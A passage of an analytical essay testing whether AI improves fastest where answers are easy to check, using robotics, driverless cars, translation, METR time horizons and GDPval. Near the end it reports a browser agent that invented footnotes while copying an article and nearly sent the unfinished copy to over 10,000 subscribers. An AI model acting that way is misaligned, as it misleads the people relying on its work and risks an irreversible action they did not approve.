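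We would expect this if a company's attention determines progress, but Google hasn't said that it trained these models on chess. Kelly presents the improvement as a sign of general progress in reasoning, which could also be right.

### Three ways to explain the pattern

Easy checking could coincide with fast progress for three reasons. It may help models learn by letting them practise more, as Wei argues. It may make benchmarks possible, which then attract people and money. Or researchers may be good at choosing tasks that are about to become solvable, in which case their benchmarks would show rapid progress even without contributing to it.

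The way people build benchmarks can also make progress look faster than it is. Suppose the best model solves 60% of the problems in some field, and someone builds a new test from only the 40% it fails. That model scores zero on the new test. If the next model solves the same problems plus another 10% of the original set, it scores 10/40, or 25%, so a gain of 10 percentage points looks like a gain of 25. Since benchmarks mostly cover tasks that are easy to score, this exaggerates progress on checkable tasks in particular.

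Studies of benchmarks give some support to the idea that researchers' attention depends on more than how easily answers can be checked. Simon Ott and colleagues (2022) examined 3,765 benchmarks for language and vision. Many never came into wide use, even though they all had scoring rules. Scores on many others quickly approached the maximum, and progress often came in unpredictable bursts. Bernard Koch and colleagues (2021) found that researchers were concentrating on fewer datasets over time. Datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the uses they counted. A benchmark's popularity therefore seems to depend partly on who publishes it.

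Neither study can show what would have happened without the benchmarks. A better test would randomly choose which tasks on a list get a benchmark and prize money. If benchmarks cause progress by attracting effort, AI should improve faster on the chosen tasks, and the difference should mostly disappear when researchers compare tasks that received equal effort. If researchers merely pick tasks that are about to become solvable, the benchmarks and prize money should make little difference. To test Wei's explanation, a developer could spend the same amount training a model on easy-to-check tasks as on hard-to-check ones, then compare the gains. The tasks would need similar amounts of training data and similar starting success rates.

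Without such an experiment, the best evidence is the order of events. Most entries in the ImageNet contest came after AlexNet had shown that a large improvement was possible, which suggests that researchers follow early success. Their extra effort probably helped too, since the error rate fell from 16.4% to 3.6% over the next three years, though processors were also getting faster.

Language models can learn to play chess very well when researchers train them for it. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 general models, and none beat an engine that plays like a human amateur. After extra chess training, a small model with 8 billion parameters came close to much larger reasoning models. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) trained a version of the language model Llama to an estimated rating of 2630, which is grandmaster level. The general models' long weakness at chess therefore probably had more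 to do with what companies chose to train them on than with any difficulty in checking a move. Even Epoch AI, which built a chess benchmark, considers the broader significance of chess to be low.

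## Driving, robots and Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer match an adult at draughts or on an intelligence test, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This is Moravec's paradox. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) gives an example from chess. Two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon University could play at grandmaster level if a person typed in the moves, but the best robot for finding and moving the pieces would have been complicated and unreliable.

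Moravec attributed the paradox to evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, and large parts of the brain became very good at it. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people do it badly. They don't notice how good they are at seeing and moving because everyone else is too. Moravec estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal at narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

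### Erdil's version

Ege Erdil thinks this explanation is partly right but incomplete. Basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. In the 2024 essay, Erdil adds the condition that evolution improves a skill only if being better at it helps an animal survive and reproduce. Communicating well is little use to an animal if the rest of its species communicates badly.

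The human genome is also too small to store finished skills, so evolution can only have improved the brain's general layout and the way it learns. Erdil estimates that the genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, while the strengths of the brain's connections would take up about 100 terabytes, 250,000 times as much. A single modern AI chip roughly matches the brain's processing power, and AI systems train on far more data than a person ever sees. Erdil concludes that if people are still better at something, their brains must learn it more efficiently, and that this should mostly be true of old skills that mattered for survival.

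Erdil therefore expects AI to automate a task early if evolution has done little to optimise people for it and if AI can train on much more data than a person sees in a lifetime. To estimate how much evolution has optimised people for a task, Erdil suggests comparing the median person with the best people after equal training. Nearly everyone ends up close to the best at skills that evolution has strongly optimised. Metabolic efficiency, for example, never differs tenfold between people, as mathematical productivity can. People tend to judge a task's difficulty by this gap between the median and the best, which is why chess looks harder to them than walking.

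Erdil treats this measure as one signal among many. It can mislead because luck also produces large gaps. Some investors earn far more than others, but that doesn't mean share prices are easy to predict.

Erdil's list of early tasks includes the abstract parts of mathematics and research, software engineering, novels, music, and substantial parts of senior management. He places car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later because their work takes dexterity.

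### Narayanan's objection

Narayanan argued in January 2026 that nobody had tested Moravec's paradox. A test would take a sample of all tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and see whether the two are related. AI researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them, which come from only two of the four possible groups: easy for both, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for AI.

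| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright a picture is, playing noughts and crosses (ignored) | Playing football (studied) |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web (studied) | Predicting share prices or hit songs (mostly ignored) |

Programmers solve thousands of tasks like those in the top left, which are easy for both people and AI, and nobody comments on them. Tasks in the bottom right, which are hard for both, yield almost no progress to report. If researchers leave out both groups, the remaining tasks that are hard for people will be easy for AI, and vice versa, even if the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated overall.

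Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Reasoning may be new, but it may depend on much older abilities, and the reasoning programs Moravec admired worked only in narrow settings with complete rules. Narayanan suggests that a lack of verifiers may be one limit on AI reasoning. An AI can play millions of games of chess and learn at once who won each, but it has no way to find out immediately which of millions of legal arguments are good.

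Narayanan's objection to Moravec's paradox applies to verifier's law too. Counterexamples to the law would be easily checked tasks where AI makes no progress and hard-to-check tasks where it advances quickly. Both are easy to overlook. Predicting tomorrow's share prices belongs to the first group, since anyone can check the prediction a day later. So do the thousands of NP-complete problems that Narayanan mentions. For example, it is easy to check whether a plan for loading parcels into ten vans keeps each van under its weight limit, but nobody knows a quick way to find such a plan in every case. Researchers work on approximate versions instead, so the exact problems rarely appear in lists of AI's failures. Wei's prediction covers only solvable tasks, which excludes many of these cases, but often nobody knows that a task is solvable until someone solves it. In the second group, fast progress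 may go unmeasured, as Wei recalls happening with summarisation and translation.

An older version of the law has already failed. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, quotes an influential 2013 economics paper in which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to do best on problems where success is quantifiable and easy to evaluate. They assumed a programmer would have to write rules for every situation. Deep learning removed that requirement, and Erdil thinks clear criteria for success now matter for other reasons, such as making reinforcement learning easier.

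### Laundry, novels and management

Erdil published the list of early and late tasks in December 2024, before most of the results were known, so it is a fairer test than a list of AI's past successes. Erdil's account and verifier's law both predict fast progress in mathematics and software, but their predictions differ for laundry, novels and management.

Folding laundry has all five of Wei's properties. People agree on whether a shirt is folded, a camera can check it in a second, the check is rarely wrong, many cameras can work at once, and a neater fold can earn a higher score. Wei's law by itself suggests that AI would learn to fold laundry early. Erdil's account suggests this would happen late, because folding depends on evolutionarily old visual and motor skills, and most people do it about equally well.

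Towel folding came late to robotics. On 3 December 2026, two weeks after Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) described folding a single towel as one of robots' trickiest tasks yet.

Erdil's account implies that AI would make progress on novels early, while verifier's law implies that this would come late. Well before robots could fold clothes in an unfamiliar home, AI wrote short fiction that many readers liked, so Erdil got the order right, although whole novels remain difficult. There is too little evidence on management to decide between the two accounts. Erdil also expected a severe shortage of data on management, and thought AI would make managers more productive rather than replace them.

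Wei can explain the laundry result because he also expected slower progress on physical tasks. Karpathy's version of the thesis explains the result better, because it also requires a task to be easy to reset and repeat. The result is evidence only against the claim that easy checking is enough for fast progress.

### A cheap check and a cheap attempt

In 2016, Google researchers reported an experiment in which up to 14 robot arms practised picking objects out of bins. A program used the gripper's position and camera pictures to check each attempt, and the arm reset the task by dropping the object back in. The robots made about 800,000 attempts in two months, whereas AlphaZero played that many games of chess in about ten minutes.

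Most chores are harder to repeat than this. Someone has to crumple the shirt again after each fold, or replace the glass the robot broke. Early in training, a robot may also damage itself. 新智元's *全球首次！杭州具身黑马比肩Figure，全身协同自主叠衣* (2026) points out that cloth changes shape with every pull, and that in a chore running from the fridge to the stove, a failure at any step means starting again.

Cheaper checks would therefore hardly help. If an attempt at folding a shirt costs $0.50 in robot time and wages, and a camera check costs $0.001, making the check free would let the same budget pay for only 0.2% more attempts. Cutting the cost of an attempt to $0.05 would let it pay for almost ten times as many.

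Slow attempts also make a robot's reliability slow to measure, even though a person could judge each folded shirt at a glance. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time, a robot would have to fold about 300 shirts in a row without a mistake, since a robot that fails exactly 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of doing so. At three minutes per shirt, that takes 15 hours, and engineers would have to repeat the test after every major change to the software.

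Comparing robots is even harder. Tony Zhao, who runs the start-up Sunday Robotics, complains that companies' videos don't show how many attempts it took before one succeeded. The companies also use different robots, rooms and objects, so it is hard to tell whether the field is improving. Image recognition researchers could all download the same pictures to test their systems, but robotics researchers can't share a physical kitchen that way. Robotics therefore does have a verification problem, but mostly in comparing robots rather than in telling whether one attempt worked.

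### What simulators can replace

Moravec predicted in 1991 that robots of the 2020s would practise a recipe many times in simulation before cooking it. He also warned that good simulators would take many patient researchers to build, because they would need facts such as how much force it takes to turn a tap.

Robots can already learn some kinds of movement very well in simulation. In 2021, researchers at ETH Zurich and Nvidia ran thousands of copies of a simulated four-legged robot on one GPU. The robot learned to walk over uneven ground in about 20 minutes, and the skill transferred to a real robot. In 2023, a University of Zurich racing drone called Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It had learned to fly in a simulator that the researchers corrected with recordings of real flights.

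Handling objects transfers less easily from simulation to the real world, because small errors in friction or contact can change the result. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's Cube using about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The researchers randomly varied the simulator's physics so that the hand would cope with the simulator's inaccuracies. The real hand solved moderately scrambled cubes 60% of the time and the hardest ones 20% of the time. An ordinary program easily worked out which moves would solve the cube, which is the part that people find hard.

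The clearest evidence comes from Google's work on picking up objects. In 2018, a robot trained only in simulation picked up unfamiliar objects 70% of the time. After 5,000 real attempts, its success rate rose to 91%, comparable to that of an earlier system that had needed 580,000. The task and the way of checking it were essentially the same, but simulation had replaced more than 99% of the real attempts.

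Simulators also explain why robots have had more trouble handling cloth than walking. Moravec's argument suggests the opposite, because walking is much older. *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), an October article in The Conversation, calls laundry "the real test" in the rest of its title. A simulator can model rigid legs on hard ground fairly accurately, but a crumpled shirt is harder to model because it can take an enormous number of shapes.

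### What more data has changed

Language models could learn from text that people had already written, but there was no comparable record of hand movements, so robotics companies have begun paying to create one. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* that Figure, which makes humanoid robots, plans to spend a billion dollars over a year paying people to film themselves doing chores.

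In September 2026, Figure tested its new model, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes it had never seen. According to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%) at chores such as folding towels, making beds and picking things up. A version with the same hardware and task data, but without initial training on Figure's large dataset, succeeded 9% of the time. No single test task made up more than 1.9% of that dataset, so the robots were not just repeating chores they had practised heavily. Performance also rose predictably as the dataset grew, much as it does for language models.

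This comparison is strong evidence that data matters, because both versions were judged on the same tasks by the same standard. A robot that fails 44% of the time would still be too unreliable for housework.

Sunday Robotics got much higher reliability on one chore. IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026) reports that the company's wheeled robot, Memo, folded laundry in unfamiliar homes more than 99% of the time, including clothes it had not trained on. Volunteers first recorded household chores while wearing a $200 sensor glove shaped like the robot's hand. Memo learned from those recordings, then practised by itself in the company's test facility. AI learns programming in the same order, with imitation raising the success rate far enough for practice to become useful.

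General-purpose models have not picked up these skills from text and code. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on physical manipulation in Robots' Last Exam, a new benchmark based on jobs such as making coffee and milk tea. Developers have put far less effort into training these models to control robots than to program, so the zeros result from a lack of data and effort as well as the difficulty of the work.

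### Driverless cars

Driving needs good perception but little dexterity, since the computer only has to steer, accelerate and brake. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. It was giving over 150,000 paid rides a week in January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). FutureSearch reports 500,000 a week by March 2026, and 6 million miles driven a week by late November.

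Waymo compared its first 270 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. They had about one injury crash every 1.5 million miles, compared with one every 260,000 miles for human drivers. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on roads the company has mapped in advance.

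A driver's safety is hard to check. A passenger can tell that one trip went well, but almost every trip does, even with a mediocre driver. Roughly one death occurs on US roads for every 80 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower than that, a fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death. Waymo's fleet would now take 40 weeks to drive that far.

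By this standard, driving is much harder to check than laundry, yet driverless taxis were carrying passengers on a large scale while robots were still learning to fold. Verifier's law predicts the reverse. Driverless taxis probably came first because they had data, money and good simulators, and because a car's controls are simple.

The cars still contact staff when they can't handle a situation. Staff can suggest a route but can't drive the car remotely. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 such requests in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles. That rate was unchanged from the previous quarter, while collisions, including minor ones, fell from about 10 to 6 per million miles, so the pace of progress again depends on the measure.

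Rare situations cause much of the remaining trouble for driverless cars. The Miami Herald reports that Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars in May after some drove into flooded roads. Its cars also kept entering closed construction zones on freeways. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company stopped its freeway rides in May, reported more than a dozen of these incidents in June and later resumed service. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into another closed section. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways six days later, and the company suspended freeway rides everywhere.

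Anyone can see when a car is in a closed lane, but six months of fixes did not solve the problem, perhaps partly because it happens so rarely. Waymo told SFist (2026) that its cars pass construction zones safely more than 10,000 times a day. If they failed once a week, that would be about one failure in 70,000 passes. Waymo would then need three weeks without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a repair had reduced the rate. Simulation can supply more of these situations, but only if engineers know what to simulate.

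### What holds robots back

For household chores, a shortage of useful experience seems to limit robots much more than the difficulty of checking their work. Google's simulator and Figure's dataset both brought large improvements without making success easier to recognise. The simulator made attempts easy to run and the dataset supplied examples, and each can partly replace the other. Checking is a more serious obstacle in driving, where a dangerous fault may show up only after millions of miles.

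The tasks are also difficult in themselves, as Moravec and Erdil argue. A person can learn to fold an unfamiliar garment after watching someone do it once or twice, and a learner driver may need 50 hours of practice. By Waymo's count, its cars have driven more miles than 300 people would in their lifetimes. AI needs far more data or attempts than people do to reach the same level at these skills.

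Progress could still be fast. Narayanan warns against taking comfort from Moravec's paradox, because computer vision looked just as hard as robotics until deep learning transformed it around 2012. If companies can make up for inefficient learning by buying more data, as Figure's results suggest, household robots could improve quickly even if no one finds a better way to check whether a towel is folded properly.

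## Comparing the cases

Robots learned to fold towels late, even though almost anyone can check whether a towel is folded. AI became good at predicting protein structures, although a laboratory may need years to check a new structure. The table compares these and the other cases. Where the tasks in a row differ, the entries describe both.

| Case | Cost and delay of a check | Agreement among judges | Stock of data | Simulator | Effort | Standing against experts |
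|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board and video games | Almost free, instant | Complete | Unlimited with self-play | Exact | Large for Go, small for Stratego | Ahead in chess, Go and Stratego |
| Protein structure | Months to years in a laboratory | High | About 100,000 structures, many more sequences | Poor | Large | Close to experiment for single proteins, unreliable for complexes |
| Weather | Almost free, after hours to weeks | High | Over 40 years of hourly records | Good | Large | Ahead of physics models on most scores |
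| Programming | Seconds for tests, longer for code quality | Complete on tests, partial on quality | Very large | Exact | Very large | Ahead in contests, unreliable on large projects |
| Mathematics | Seconds to hours in Lean, minutes to years for readers | High on proofs, low on insight | Large in ordinary language, small in Lean | Exact in Lean | Large since 2024 | Perfect olympiad scores, proofs of famous open problems |
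| Writing | $7.50 for two short excerpts, about $80 for a novel | Low | Very large | None | Modest | Mixed on short pieces, behind on novels |
| Forecasting and strategy | Weeks to years for events, often impossible for decisions | Complete on events, low on decisions | Large for news, small for decisions | Simplified worlds only | Modest | Level on short-range forecasts, unknown on decisions |
| Research | Minutes with a fixed score, years for a new direction | Close to chance on proposals | Many papers, few records of choices | Small experiments only | Very large | Ahead on some defined experiments, behind on choosing questions |
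| Image recognition | Instant once a picture has a label | High | Over a million labelled pictures | Not needed | Large after 2012 | Ahead of a trained person on ImageNet |
| Driving and household robots | Seconds for a towel, hundreds of millions of miles for road deaths | High | Large for driving, small for chores | Good for driving, poor for cloth | Large | Safer than ordinary drivers on mapped roads, behind on chores |

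The prices and amounts of data come from measurements or published estimates. The entries for simulators and effort are judgements, as are those for agreement, except in writing and research, where researchers measured it. Most of the standings are based on test results, but the tests use different baselines. For example, Waymo compares its cars with ordinary drivers, while weather centres compare AI with another program.

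Running a regression on this table would be a mistake, because it has six factors (cost, delay, agreement, data, simulators and effort) and only ten results to explain. Six columns of random numbers would on average account for two-thirds of the variation among ten cases. The factors also tend to occur together. In games, for example, one program supplies both the verdict and the simulator. Adding more cases of the same kind would not help much, because these are mostly famous successes and well-known puzzles, which leave out most tasks that nobody has tried to automate.

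### Pairs that differ in one main way

Some closely matched pairs are more informative. Proteins and RNA have similar blind checks but very different results, which suggests that a good check can't make up for a shortage of data. Forecasters scored the weather in much the same way before and after AI overtook the physics models, so easier scoring can't explain why AI overtook them when it did. In olympiad mathematics, ordinary-language systems caught up with formal ones although their proofs were harder to check, which suggests that having plenty of text can matter more than having an exact verifier. Ataraxos succeeded at Stratego where DeepNash had fallen short under the same rules, so a better learning method can matter even when checking already takes no effort.

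These pairs can show that other factors matter, but they provide little evidence of how much checking contributes, because the check stays about the same in three of them and the amount of data also changes in the fourth. The best evidence for the effect of checking comes from experiments that changed only the feedback. When *TasteVal* hid the scores from AI models doing research, the models used their computing time less than half as efficiently, although the drop was not statistically significant. In the short-story experiment, replacing a strong grader with a weak one cut the improvement by 92%.

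Translation allows another close comparison, because the same scoring formula works for languages with very different amounts of available text. In 2022 Meta released FLORES-200, a set of about 3,000 sentences that professionals had translated into some 200 languages. A program can score a new translation into French or Yoruba by counting how many short sequences of letters it shares with the professional version.

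Nathaniel Robinson and colleagues tested ChatGPT on this benchmark in 2023. It matched or beat conventional translation programs in some widely written languages but did worse in 84.1% of the languages tested. The amount of material that existed in a language best predicted ChatGPT's relative performance. The result is now three years old, and current models probably trail in a smaller share of languages.

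A model can learn to translate into a language from very little data. In 2024 Google gave its model Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a dictionary and a few hundred translated sentences for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that almost all the benefit of such a book came from its translated examples rather than its explanations of grammar.

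The translation comparison therefore supports the view that progress depends more on data than on easy checking, with some reservations. Counting the letters a translation shares with a reference version can penalise a good translation that uses different words, and Kalamang, like Tlingit, has few speakers who could judge it better. Companies also have less to gain from serving a few hundred people than from serving millions.

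### Time horizons in different fields

The contrasts so far are about how good AI is. To compare how fast it improves, researchers need a common scale, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* tried to provide one in July 2025. It used nine existing benchmarks, along with measurements or estimates of how long people would take on the tasks. For most fields, METR assumed that a model's chance of success falls with the length of the task:

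chance of success = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon and c is the chance of guessing the answer. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR used a β of about 0.6 when it had only an overall score. With that value, and if guessing didn't help, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete half of one-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

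Models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, contest mathematics and software, doubling every two to six months. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks operating a computer through its screen or web pages, but were growing at a similar rate. METR measured Tesla's driving software by the time between failures, which took about 20 months to double.

A program can check computer use automatically, much as it checks software, so the large difference in level between the two must have another cause. Inaccurate mouse clicks were behind 75% of the failures examined for one computer-use benchmark. At one doubling every four months, AI would close a hundredfold gap in a little over two years. Driving fits verifier's law better, since AI improved at it slowly and safety is hard to check. But driving is also a physical task, and the figures came from a single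 company.

Later work on METR's software tasks suggests that the growth rates are more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. This changed the doubling times by less than 10%, while a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even if two fields had errors that large in opposite directions, the ratio between their horizons would be off by a factor of about five, much less than the 40-fold gap.

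Equal growth rates may not mean equal progress, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that software tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. In 2025 the computer-use horizons were at most a few minutes. If the same pattern holds for computer-use tasks, those models may have needed less improvement for each doubling than the software models did.

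The bigger problem for testing verifier's law is the choice of tasks. METR warned that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so models can easily improve at them through RL. It also suspected that researchers choose fields that are about to progress. The study had no data on most of the skills used in management or nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the US. It compares checkable tasks with one another, so we can't use it to estimate how much slower progress would be on tasks that are hard to check.

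### What the newer measurements add

The trend has continued on tasks with clear answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of tasks that models can complete was doubling every 3.6 months.

METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful in November, but Newsroom America reports that newer models were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models can therefore improve at work that needs an expert's opinion to check. Two grades on a rough scale aren't enough to calculate a growth rate, and METR's Matt Putz expects such trends to remain hard to establish.

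AI agents look less capable in companies' records of their own work than on benchmarks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes OpenAI's November figures, in which its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. A 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks would be at least ten times as long. The two sets of tasks differ in many ways besides how easy they are to check, and some of OpenAI's harder tasks may have been quite checkable. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model), even though an engineer can usually test whether such code works and how fast it runs.

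Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made a stricter comparison using the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The task lengths projected from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections implied. This is some of the most direct evidence that AI is improving more slowly on everyday work, as well as performing at a lower level.

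The 80% threshold may exaggerate the difference, because employees sometimes assign tasks that cannot be done as described. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, a model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam's projections also started from a general index of ability, because METR had not measured every model directly.

Here too, the effect of developers' effort is hard to separate from the effect of easy checking. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of METR's longer tasks involve cybersecurity and training machine-learning models, skills that OpenAI has openly targeted. A company can buy more practice problems of the same kind. METR's task set at the time had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most, so one or two more successes could lengthen the measured time horizon considerably.

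### GDPval and the cost of expert opinion

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, avoids part of this selection problem. Its designers started with 44 occupations that contribute heavily to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks from their work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts then compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. A comparison took more than an hour on average, and two experts agreed about 71% of the time.

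By the standards of Wei's essay, this is a slow, expensive and noisy check, yet scores rose quickly. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, matched or beat the professional in 38.8% of comparisons. GPT-5.2 did so in 70.9% that December. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) treated the later result as parity with experts and judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 was probably better still.

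GDPval is a serious problem for the idea that AI improves quickly only where a program can mark the answers. A defender of the idea could reply that developers don't need to use expensive expert grading in training. OpenAI built an automatic grader that agreed with the experts 66% of the time, almost as often as the experts agreed with each other. Much of the work in GDPval also involves spreadsheets, documents and calculations, so skills from programming and mathematics probably carried over. We can't tell how much automatic grading and these skills each contributed to progress on GDPval, because OpenAI has not published a comparison that separates them.

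Win rates can also make modest improvements look large. If an AI's report is nearly as good as a professional's, fixing a few errors may be enough to make most experts prefer it.

GDPval tasks are still tidier than most jobs, because each comes with its instructions and files. Epoch AI argues that this is why AI reached parity on the benchmark while its economic effects remained small. Its essay reports tests of AI on three tasks from the author's own job, including copying a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter site, which the author could do in about two hours. In early 2026, ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text but invented the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the unfinished copy to more than 10,000 subscribers.

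A person can check a copied article by looking at the two pages, so difficult verification doesn't explain the failure. The author gave AI only a 10% chance of doing the whole job by the end of 2026, and a 5% chance of writing such articles to the required standard by then, even after two rounds of comments. The author expects slow progress in writing because improvements in prose are hard to measure and because software engineering is a much larger market. By the essay's figures, US software engineers earn about $226 billion a year in total and writers about $25 billion.

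### One curve or many?

Epoch AI's work on benchmark scores offers another way to ask whether AI's abilities advance together. Its capabilities index gives each model one number for ability, C, and each benchmark one for difficulty, D, and predicts

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α is how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. One number per model works fairly well because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In November 2025, Epoch's Greg Burnham looked for the patterns that best explain differences between models' scores. The main one was general ability. The next separated models that were good at acting as agents from those that were better at mathematics and images, and Burnham called it "Claudiness" after the models that had most of it.

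OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading US companies, now each track a version of the index. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes its version, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) describes how METR used Anthropic's version to estimate how much Anthropic has sped up.

Abilities can share a general factor and still improve at different speeds. Suppose four successive models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a mathematics test and 20, 22, 24 and 26 on a writing test. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, although the mathematics score is rising ten times as fast. The index also includes only tasks that have benchmarks, so it leaves out much of the work that is hardest to check.

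In June 2026, Anthropic made the stronger claim that every capability it can measure "has so far followed the same curve", including code quality and success on open-ended tasks. Claude's success rate on Anthropic employees' most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude judged these sessions, and Anthropic acknowledges that changes in what employees ask for can affect the rate in the short term. Success rates and speedups can't literally follow the same curve, but the evidence supports the looser claim that all these measures have been rising without an obvious slowdown.

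Toby Ord objects that AI has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Anthropic's measurements don't cover these abilities. Anthropic itself reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, but suggests that AI may later acquire research taste, as it did the ability to explain jokes.

Ord seems right about the present level. METR's grades for evaluation design and Claude's better choices of next steps both suggest improvement, which favours Anthropic's view of the pace. But neither test measures whether a model can open up a new field, and if one did, researchers might need years to recognise it. The qualification "we can measure" is therefore important, because a skill could lag far behind without affecting any of Anthropic's charts.

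### Can one factor replace another?

The cases fit Karpathy's rough formula less well than the idea that AI has two ways to learn, by copying good answers and by practising. A simple sketch of how many good answers a developer can collect is

good answers ≈ E + pB / (a + v)

E is the number of correct examples that already exist. In the other term, which represents practice, B is the budget, a is the cost of an attempt, v is the cost of checking it, and p is the chance that the attempt succeeds.

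Suppose a developer has $100,000, each attempt costs ten cents, and 1% of attempts succeed. Practice yields about 9,900 good answers if an automatic check costs a tenth of a cent, but only 99 if an expert charges $10 per check. The difference hardly matters if the developer already has a million correct examples, but it determines whether practice is worthwhile if the developer has none.

Stored answers and practice can therefore replace each other to some extent. Protein and weather models relied mainly on stored answers, AlphaZero relied on practice alone, and programming models used both. The formula leaves out how much a system learns from each answer, which better methods increased in Stratego and protein prediction.

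Learning by practice, though, works only when attempts are cheap, some of them succeed, and a cheap and reliable judge can identify the successes. Early agents playing Montezuma's Revenge had too few successes, household robots' attempts are expensive, and fiction has no cheap and reliable judge. Someone also has to pay for either route, as developers' long neglect of chess in language models suggests.

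How far a model can get by copying depends on where the answers came from. A model that imitates human novels has no example better than the best of them. Protein structures and weather records come from measurements of nature, so models trained on them could become more accurate than human experts. This helps explain why AI could surpass the experts in those two fields without RL, while programming models needed RL to surpass the people they had copied.

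The strict form of Wei's law, that ease of training is proportional to ease of checking, fits the cases poorly. Karpathy's three conditions for practice fit better, especially with *ARC-AGI-3*'s added condition that the model must already know enough about the subject. The cases best fit the view that cheap, reliable checking speeds up progress when attempts are also cheap and sometimes succeed, but matters much less when a large stock of correct answers already exists. This view applies most clearly to language models since 2024, when companies began to spend heavily on RL.

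This version could still be wrong. Research directions have no quick check and no large record of good and bad choices, so AI should improve at choosing them more slowly than at programming if companies put similar effort into both. GDPval is a reason not to be too confident in that prediction, because its scores rose quickly on work that experts needed an hour to judge.
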